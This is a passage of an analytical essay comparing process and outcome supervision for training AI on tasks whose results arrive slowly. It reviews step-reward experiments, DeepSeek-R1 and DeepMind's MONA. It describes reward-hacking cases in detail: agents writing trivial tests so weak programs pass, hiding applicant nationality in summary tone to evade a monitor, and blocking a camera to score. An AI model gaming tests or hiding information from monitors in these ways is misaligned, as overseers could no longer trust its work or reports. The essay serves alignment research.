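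Their method also works in rounds, using the results of earlier rounds to decide what to try next. A computer game can return those results in seconds. With a five-year delay, ten rounds take fifty years, even if the company runs a hundred projects at once.

### Correct labels and human judges

The signal fades less with intermediate inspections, because each step's effect only has to be detectable at the next one. Emadi shows that even spacing is best when every stage blurs the signal equally. With 50 results and a horizon of 14 steps, a 50-stage project needs three inspections.

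An inspection could be a test of a prototype, which is an early result that Karnofsky's version of process supervision would keep out of the reward. It could also be a judge's opinion of the work so far, in which case the calculation assumes that the judge is right.

Both sides of the theoretical debate assume accurate feedback on each step. Jia and colleagues assume that step-by-step data contain the true reward for each step. Emadi likewise defines process supervision as access to the ground truth, although a supplementary remark covers inspectors who sometimes raise false alarms or miss faults. DeepMind's annotators could come close to this standard because they had reference solutions, but a director reading a five-year plan has none.

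Judges' random mistakes do limited damage because a developer can average them out by collecting more scores, but more scores don't remove a bias that the judges share. If every judge overrates confident memos, a thousand judges will teach an AI to write confident memos more reliably than ten would. The theorems compare results with a perfect judge, but a developer in a slow field has to choose between scarce results and a fallible judge.

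### A break-even example

A simple calculation, using illustrative figures that describe no real industry, shows how many results it takes to replace a fallible judge. The judge scores each proposal beforehand, and her scores have a correlation of ρ with the eventual results. The alternative is a linear predictor, which multiplies each of k independent features of a proposal, such as its budget and market size, by a weight and adds them up. With unlimited data, the predictor's forecasts would have a correlation of R with results. In practice, its weights must be estimated from n resolved cases.

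Each weight comes with an estimation error, which adds noise to the forecasts and no information. With every feature and the result scaled to a variance of 1, the variance of that error is about (1 − R²)/(n − k − 1) for each weight. The correlation between the forecasts and new results is therefore roughly

R² / √( R² + k(1 − R²)/(n − k − 1) ).

The predictor matches the judge when this equals ρ, which happens at about

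n = k + 1 + k(1 − R²)ρ² / ( R²(R² − ρ²) ).

The table uses R = 0.5. The last column is calculated as if the company starts ten projects a year and each takes five years to resolve.

| Features (k) | Judge's correlation (ρ) | Resolved cases needed | Years until the company has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 33 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 70 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 135 | 18.5 |
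| 50 | 0.40 | 318 | 36.8 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 690 | 74.0 |

A simple predictor needs only 14 cases to match a weak judge. This takes 6.4 years, five of which are spent waiting for the last project's outcome. In a complicated field, a predictor needs decades to match a good judge, because it must first estimate 50 weights and come close to the best performance it can reach.

Developers can use archived outcomes instead of waiting for new ones. If an industry has records of 135 comparable projects, with the same 50 features and the final results, a developer can fit the predictor immediately and outperform the judge whose correlation is 0.3. A long delay leaves the developer short of cases only where nobody has kept records or the work is new.

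But old cases become less useful as the market changes. If the best formula's correlation with results is 0.5 in the archive but only 0.35 today, matching the same judge takes about 466 old cases instead of 135. Even if nothing else changes, once the AI learns what the predictor rewards, it will write proposals that look less and less like those in the archive, so the archive will cover new proposals less well.

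As ρ approaches R, the denominator in the formula approaches zero, so the number of cases needed grows without limit. A judge whose correlation is above the predictor's ceiling, say 0.55 against 0.5, stays ahead however large the archive, because she knows something that the features don't include. She may have met the founders, for instance. The developer can raise the ceiling by recording more features, but each one adds a weight to estimate.

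A developer who can use any method, though, can combine the judge and the predictor. With 50 features and the original ceiling of 0.5, about 80 cases are enough to give a predictor a correlation of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the judge. If the two draw on entirely different information, the best weighted average of their scores reaches 0.36. Outcome data can therefore help well before the predictor matches the judge, and how much it helps depends on whether the judge has already taken the same features into account.

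## Experiments that grade steps and experiments that grade answers

Researchers can compare process and outcome supervision on the same mathematical work, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps. In the first experiments, step labels did about as well as answer checks on school arithmetic and clearly better on harder problems. In 2025, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at mathematics without being rewarded for individual steps in its mathematical training.

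### School arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues tested their models on 1,319 grade-school problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step, as in the face-mask solution. Annotators estimated it by reading 200 solutions with right answers from each model.

The models trained purely on outcomes learned only from checks of their final answers. Others learned to imitate full solutions that people had written, which counts as process supervision here because someone who understood the problem had chosen every step. Some of these models then went through reinforcement learning. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose which one to submit.

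| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then answer checks | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Answer checks | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
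| Imitation, then answer-trained rewards | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then step-trained rewards | Step-trained reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With a majority vote, answer checks and imitation differ by about one percentage point on final answers, and answer checks need far less human writing. But they leave many more right answers resting on bad reasoning. (The size of that gap is uncertain. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7 if one was enough.)

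The answer-trained reward model was surprisingly good at catching bad reasoning. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time with the answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn against expecting the same in other fields, where a bad step can improve the measured result.

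The last two rows give a rough estimate of how much competitiveness a developer would lose if restricted to step labels. The step-trained system gets 12.9 per cent of answers wrong, and the best system that uses results gets 12.7 per cent wrong, a difference of about three problems in the whole test. However, the step-trained system also relied on results indirectly, because the researchers had human labels for only 1,560 solutions and so built its reward model by adjusting the answer-trained one.

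### Competition mathematics and OpenAI's claim

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. Their labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI released the dataset, PRM800K, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

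The researchers then tested how well a reward model could pick a correct solution from many. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the reward model chose one, and a program checked its answer. The step-trained reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was right. Its choices were correct on 78.2 per cent of the problems. The answer-trained reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the step-trained model as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained model got 72.9 per cent right, the answer-trained model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

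Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of grading steps to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so a reward model learns little from one more failed attempt unless a label shows where the error is. They also think scale explains why the DeepMind experiment found so little difference, since a few step labels do about as well as many answer checks.

But the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The answer-trained model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the labellers who graded steps had concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. To compare the methods on the same solutions, the researchers used the large step-trained model to label them in place of people, then trained small reward models on identical sets. One learned from the large model's labels for each step, up to the first mistake. Another learned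 from its single label for whether the whole solution was sound, and a third learned from the answer key. Step labels gave the best results at every quantity of data. The single label gave better results than the answer key because the large model marked solutions as wrong when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues compared process supervision with two forms of outcome supervision, one using a judge's single verdict on each solution and the other using an answer key. They considered the single verdict the fairer baseline because lucky right answers are arguably too common in their dataset, but they invited readers to decide for themselves. I think the choice matters a good deal for slow domains. The single verdict is an opinion of finished work, like a board's rating of a five-year plan. This part of the experiment therefore compares two ways of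 questioning the same judge, and asking where the work goes wrong produces a better reward model than asking for an overall view. That finding is more likely to carry over to strategy than the result against the answer key, since strategy has no answer key.

OpenAI announced the research as evidence of a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". The selection tests support the claim about performance. The claim about alignment rests on the argument that process supervision rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, so the model's reasoning should be easier to follow, whereas outcome supervision may reward any route to the answer. OpenAI hoped that a safer method with better performance would spread by itself, but said nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

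The announcement described a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". But in the experiments, the reward model only chose among finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them. A model trained against a reward model for thousands of rounds has many more opportunities to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The step labels also depended on the answer key. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers used the key to find convincing wrong solutions to label.

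### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case in which a developer did train the writer at scale. For its first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the system attempt each question 16 times. A program compared each final answer with the key, or ran the code against tests, and training then increased the likelihood of attempts that scored above the average for that question. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Training ran for 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total, all of them checked. Accuracy on a hard American school competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and the model developed habits such as rechecking its work without being told to.

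DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models, and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", while retraining it takes more computing and complicates the rest of the training process. DeepSeek published no scores with this account, and added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable. It still found step-level reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is how OpenAI's experiment had used them.

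*Stop Summation* (2025) describes this hacking in runs that trained a model on a step-level reward model's scores. When the reward was the sum of all the step scores, the model learned to produce thinking steps and avoid the solution steps that might lose it points. With a different baseline calculation, it learned to pack everything into one step, which defeats the purpose of grading step by step. Adding checked answers to the reward helped, but one run that included them and doubled the weight on the step scores still collapsed at round 365.

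DeepSeek's objection that reward models can be hacked applies to every kind of learned reward model. For reasoning tasks, it rejected models that grade answers as well as those that grade steps, and used fixed rules instead. A developer working on five-year strategy has no such rules. DeepSeek had none for open-ended questions either, so it used a reward model trained on preferences between answers. It limited this to the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage because longer training risked reward hacking.

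Other developers quickly followed DeepSeek on tasks where rules can check the answer. By May 2025, a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had covered attempts to reproduce the work, and researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to tool use, information retrieval and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's choice to reward answers rather than steps mainly to its tasks, since step rewards are unnecessary when answers can be checked. It adds that checking only the outcome may not be enough for tasks such as creative writing.

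DeepSeek did measure the effect of one small form of process supervision. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred reasoning they could read.

### Step labels made from answers

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a reward model for mathematics that uses automatic step labels instead of human ones. The method completes a solution several times from each step and scores the step by the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75.

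This is still outcome supervision, because each step's score is an average of results, so it misses the same errors that results miss. The line claiming that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" would probably score well, since the next line can still reach 12. A sound step may score badly if the model tends to get what follows wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the estimate as still "anchored to the final target". The same survey covers PRIME, which skips the separate labelling stage and derives step rewards from outcome labels while the main model trains.

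The labels are also noisy. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, 264,000 examples. Labels from an AI judge came second, and labels from repeated completions came last despite being the most numerous.

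The method makes the shortage of outcomes worse for slow work. A company would have to finish 160 launches to label one 20-step launch plan with eight completions per step.

### A judge trained only on answers

A more surprising result comes from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026), which trained a model to judge solutions rather than write them. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels.

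A judge who checks the steps carefully should predict the answer better, so rewarding good predictions should also reinforce careful checking. ProcessBench scores combine the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first error with the share of sound solutions it passes. With only 3,200 solutions, this method raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus scored about 79 without special training, and o1-mini scored 87.9. An older model scored 56.5 after training on OpenAI's human labels and 28.9 after training on Math-Shepherd-style labels.

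Most of the gain depended on the judge's written reasoning. In a version where the judge gave its labels without reasoning first, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Although the judge got better at finding errors, it barely got better at choosing answers. When it picked one solution out of eight, it was right 72.8 per cent of the time before training and 73.3 per cent after.

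Fan and colleagues also worked out when the method should fail. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels and R the judge's first reading of the solution, before it reasons. P is the share of its final predictions that are wrong. H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Then

information about the steps in the judge's reasoning ≥ H(D given R) − H(P) − H(D given Y and R).

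The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know exactly which steps were sound. It is small in mathematics. Suppose half the solutions are right, the judge mispredicts the outcome for 10 per cent of them, and the step labels correctly predict the outcome 98 per cent of the time. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0.14, or 0.39 bits, so the reasoning must contain some information about the steps.

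Now suppose the judge reads launch plans, half of them sound, and that sound plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and flawed ones 40 per cent. Even a judge who spots every flaw will mispredict 40 per cent of the launches. The bound is 1 − 0.97 − 0.97, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing. The judge might still learn to check plans, but the reward gives it little incentive to, because perfect checking earns 0.6 on average and tossing a coin earns 0.5.

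The experiments partly support this. Fan and colleagues tried the same training on records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching the web or using software. Three models improved at finding an agent's first mistake, but only by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one of them got worse on one of the four tests. An agent often fails because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. Even in mathematics, one weaker model kept getting better at predicting outcomes, apparently by using a shortcut, while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined.

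This method matters for slow domains because some of them could accumulate 3,200 finished cases. An industry with 500 launches a year and a five-year wait for results would have that many after about eleven years. A developer could then have the trained judge label the steps of new plans before anyone carries them out. But such a judge would bring outcomes back into the training, just as a predictor fitted to past returns would.

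### Step rewards for agents on long tasks

Work on agents has moved back towards step-level feedback. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found throughout that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. One person classified the papers, mostly using automatic rules, so the survey is better evidence of a trend than of how well the methods work. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent could improve on both without getting better at the task.

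Many of these signals still come from outcomes. *AttnSR* (2026) divides the reward for one outcome among the steps that led to it, without anyone judging the steps themselves. It traces which earlier steps a model was attending to when it produced its final response, and gives those steps a share of the reward. Whether the share is positive or negative depends on how the last step compares with a running average. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this method improved results at every checkpoint and needed 29.9 per cent fewer interactions with the simulation.

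*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) does use a judge, and adds the judge's average score for each action to the reward for the final outcome. It cites earlier findings that combining the two consistently works better than rewarding outcomes alone for agents that operate software, play text games or write code. However, the judge's input includes what happened immediately after the action, such as the output of a command, and MONA keeps this kind of early result out of the reward.

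*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) takes another approach, checking an agent's intermediate work against explicit conditions and the evidence the agent has recorded. A business could check the sources and calculations in a strategy memo the same way. But each check establishes only the property it tests, so a memo can pass all of them and still recommend a bad launch.

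### Answer keys on both sides of the comparison

Every task in these experiments has an answer that arrives within minutes or hours, so the results measure how much step labels add when outcomes are plentiful. Slow feedback would hurt outcome-based supervision, since DeepSeek could not have checked 5.3 million attempts if each had taken five years. It would also hurt process-based supervision, because the judges of steps relied on reference solutions, final answers or the next event. Without these, the step labels would probably be worse, though none of the experiments measured by how much.

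A mathematics experiment could more closely resemble a domain where outcomes arrive slowly. Researchers would hide the answers from the people labelling the steps and give the outcome-trained system only 50 checked solutions. A third system would get both the step labels and the 50 checked solutions. Researchers would then train all three systems at length and mark their work with the full answer key. The gap between the third system and the one trained on step labels alone would measure how much competitiveness process supervision loses when results are scarce.

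## Experiments that reward foresight instead of consequences

The people who labelled steps in the mathematics experiments usually had the answer in front of them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested MONA, the training method that Byrnes mentions, in which nothing that happens at later steps affects what an AI learns about the current one. Rohin Shah confirmed that it was the same idea Byrnes had described two years earlier, in a comment on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*.

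### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action for everything that follows from it. In a situation s, training pushes the AI towards the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action itself, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. E is the average over possible futures, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make distant rewards count for less. If an email to a supplier leads to a contract six steps later, the reward for the contract also reinforces sending such emails.

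MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place. The AI learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the overseer's foresight approval of the action. The optimisation is short-sighted because no later reward reaches back to this action. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer can think ten years ahead when she gives it. In practice, the developer lets the AI work through a whole task, cuts the record into single steps, and trains on each step as if it were a complete task.

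MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone. Under MONA, an AI gains nothing from an action that sets up a higher reward later. It still gains from misleading the overseer about the action she is judging.

### Three tasks with a loophole

In each of three tasks, the researchers trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA. Both got the same feedback, and the only difference was whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

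In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

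This invites cheating. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the agent's programs pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the later reward for passing, which brings the totals to 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the initial 0.1 and favours neither.

After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was exploiting the loophole. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. The ordinary agent got the higher measured reward, as expected, because only ordinary training maximises the total reward. But the MONA agent's programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Its own tests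 were more varied, so to pass them it had to come closer to solving the problem.

The size of that improvement depends on an artificially low starting point. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told both agents to act as bad programmers to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, the ordinary agent still learned to cheat, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

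In the second task, the agent accepted or rejected loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

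The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but her "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on applications made no difference to its performance.

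In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone instead of stating it, probably because Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training. The monitor's approval therefore mattered little here. MONA prevented the cheating by stopping the reward for the decision from shaping the summary.

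The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could score with both boxes if it first used one to block the camera's view. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data the DeepMind team released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did what the researchers intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did what they intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

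Under MONA, an agent that already blocked the camera in every game unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore remove a trick that an agent has already found, as well as make an agent less likely to find one.

Developers cannot estimate from these tasks how much competitiveness they would usually lose by using MONA, because the researchers designed every task to contain a loophole. The researchers also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to make the bidders collude, but left it out of their main results after the bidders competed honestly under both methods. A reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks without a deliberate loophole. Shah replied that the team had tried more realistic settings, but that multi-step training of language models was very hard to get working at the time, with or without MONA, and that most of the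 team had since moved on to other work.

The coding task does resemble slow work in one way, since the agent helps set the standard for judging it later. Suppose a board rates an AI's strategy every quarter. The profits are years away, so no real outcome enters the training, but ordinary reinforcement learning would still use the autumn rating to reward what the AI did in spring. That would reward it for setting easy targets. A developer who wants MONA's protection therefore has to keep later ratings, as well as real outcomes, from affecting the reward for earlier steps.

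Step-by-step rewards alone do not give this protection, because ordinary training adds them up. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) describes a training run with separate rewards for the outcome and for smaller matters such as correctly formatted actions. The total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

### Poorer approval and longer horizons

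In the camera game, the approval came from a near-perfect judge. The researchers computed a policy that pushed in exactly one box, and scored each action by how well that policy would do afterwards. To imitate a less reliable judge, they added random noise to the scores. The more noise they added, the less consistently the fully short-sighted agent did the task.

Letting the agent look a few steps ahead often solved the problem. In this version of MONA, the agent learns to maximise its immediate rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end of them. Even when the approval was very noisy, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent did the task well and never cheated. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval.

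Lengthening the horizon generally improved performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the researchers could allow a longer horizon before the cheating started. They point out that in real work, a developer will not know how many steps the simplest hack takes and will have to guess cautiously.

This adjustment matters for slow projects because it lets the AI learn from early results. With a horizon of one month, an AI working on a product launch could learn from the supplier's reply and the first prototype test, and the overseer's judgment would replace results from the remaining five years. The developer would recover some of the benefits lost under strict process supervision, but would risk any hack that can succeed within a month. Similarly, for AI agents that operate computers, Shah said in a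 comment on the blog post that he would probably let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, since this seemed safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

The researchers added only random noise, however, and did not test a bias that all the judges share.

### Six ways to construct approval

An overseer who checks her judgment by trying things out can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the summary's approval score. The agent never benefited from its own later decisions, but it still learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality without any sign of doing so.

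Approval is therefore safer when it depends on whether a plan looks good to the overseer rather than on what the plan leads to. This rules out step scores like Math-Shepherd's. The paper arranges six ways of constructing approval roughly from safest to least safe. The table's right-hand column applies them to a product launch that takes five years to succeed or fail.

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What a five-year launch would require |
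|---|---|
| She imagines finishing the project herself, and approves actions that would help her do so | Her time |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does next | Her time |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Days or months of work |
| She finishes the project herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | A realistic market simulator, or five years |
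| The AI finishes the project in a simulator, and she uses the result | A realistic market simulator |
| The AI finishes the project in reality, and she uses the result | Five years |

Having the overseer imagine how she would finish the project herself is very safe but restrictive, because she approves only of actions that fit a plan she could carry out. People can often judge a plan they could not have produced, so Farquhar and colleagues expect predicting an action's usefulness to be the better choice in many cases. They used approval based on predicted usefulness in their main experiments. The last method in the table is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

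Slow feedback rules out most of the less safe methods for everybody. A company that cannot wait five years for each score, and has no realistic simulator of its market, can use only the first three methods, whichever team it belongs to. MONA's restriction on approval puts a developer at very little disadvantage in such a field, because it mainly forbids scores that nobody could collect in time.

Forecasters can still reintroduce the loophole. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders favored it. A predictor fitted to old company accounts has the same weakness, since it forecasts recorded profits however a company obtained them. But it was not fitted to the results of the AI's own launches, so the AI cannot influence it by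 manipulating those results. If the company keeps refitting the predictor as the AI's launches finish, their results will shape the AI's rewards after a delay of several years.

### What MONA can achieve and what it leaves unsolved

Two theorems in the paper show that short-sighted training doesn't have to limit performance if the approval is good enough. If the overseer's scores match the true value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If the scores match how well a human expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better.

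Suppose an expert usually hires supplier A. If asked, she would correctly estimate that her project has a 40 per cent chance of success with A and a 50 per cent chance with B. An AI that imitated her would hire A, but one that maximised her approval would hire B. The second AI can make small improvements like this at every step. However, the theorem assumes that her estimates are right, and an expert in a field where outcomes arrive slowly has seen few results to check them against.

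MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the coding task, for example, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and some agents did this before the penalty for long programs removed the advantage. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models on simple grid games, suggests that standard changes to exploration and credit assignment may not fix failures caused by a flawed reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful than multi-step ones. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

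For strategic advice, the protection MONA gives depends heavily on the size of a step. If an AI delivers a five-year strategy as one memo, the whole job is a single step, and MONA amounts to training the AI on how good the memo looks. This loses nothing compared with ordinary training on the same judgments, but it gives no extra protection against a memo that looks better than it is. MONA protects more when the AI carries out the strategy over hundreds of actions, which an overseer can approve one at a time.

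Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance where the best strategies look wrong to people, as AlphaGo's move 37 did. In 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes one such correction. During training, an agent that navigated screens and received most of its reward on the last turn began giving much shorter answers while its reward rose sharply. The researchers stopped this by giving the agent fewer kinds of action to choose from. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA might already be worth using in special cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them.

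The camera game also shows that performance can fall a long way when approval comes from a model instead of a near-perfect judge. Heath trained two simple classifiers on records of play, one to estimate the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the chance that it was part of cheating. The difference between the two estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 per cent of the time.

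This may be due more to the amount of training than to learned approval. Heath's run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his settings had only one run each. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might bring back the performance, the cheating or both.

### Ngo's objection

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah take one of their worries from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had argued against short-sighted training in 2020. Even if training never rewards long-term planning, an AI may plan anyway, and choose an action now that commits its later self to some goal of its own. Ngo had a simple mathematical reason to doubt that short-sighted training produces short-sighted thinking. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. A developer could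 replace approval with the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′).

If an agent always chooses the best action, these rewards add up over a whole task to M(s, a), because the other terms cancel. Ordinary long-sighted training on R therefore favours exactly the same actions as short-sighted training on M. If an AI needs to think ahead to do well under either kind of training, it needs to do so under both.

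Ngo's objection about competitiveness was that a supervisor who trains an AI by approval has to understand in advance why each action will help. In ordinary training, she only has to recognise a good result, and the AI works out which actions led to it. AlphaGo's developers would have had to understand the merits of every move before training the program to make it, which Ngo thought would have set the project back by years or decades.

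He also doubted that the extra work would make the AI much safer. In his example, an AI writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to slip in propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If her forecast is detailed enough to include the propaganda, she may fall for it. If it is too vague to include the propaganda, it may also be too vague for her to tell a good opening from a bad one.

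Shah agreed that short-sighted training need not lead to short-sighted thinking, but his main reply was that small mistakes do less damage in approval than in rewards. An AI rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game can learn to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly, but a person watching would not approve of each turn of the wheel. A small flaw in a reward can make a disastrous plan the highest-scoring one, whereas the plan scores well under approval only if the supervisor keeps endorsing its steps. Converting approval into Ngo's equivalent reward would also waste the supervisor's work, because the AI would have to rediscover which actions deserved the credit.

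The later DeepMind experiments support part of this reply. Given the same flawed feedback, the ordinary agents learned to cheat and the MONA agents did not. But the experiments do not answer the objection about competitiveness, because the overseers only had to do easy tasks such as checking that a test is correct, which takes far less foresight than judging the first move of a five-year plan.

When results take years or decades to arrive, the supervisor has to use foresight whichever method the developer chooses. Shah pointed out that nobody can wait 100 years to give an AI feedback on a single action. Ngo had already accepted this for plans that last years or decades, because waiting to give rewards would take too long. He expected most long-sighted training to take place in simulations, where finishing a task takes few resources, or on work whose consequences appear within minutes. For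 slow projects, his objection applies mainly to consequences that appear after a week or a month, such as a reply that shows whether an email was a good idea. He suggested that supervisors could wait for these before giving their approval, but conceded that this would leave them more open to manipulation.

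## Experiments on people judged by process or by results

Ngo suggested that an overseer could wait a week to see how an action turned out. She would then have more information than an overseer who judges the action beforehand, but she may still judge it less accurately. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that people rate the same decision more highly when it happens to turn out well, even when they already know everything the decision maker knew.

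### The same decision with two endings

In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Every student rated both versions, with other cases in between.

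Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect their ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

A reader of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected their ratings. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won.

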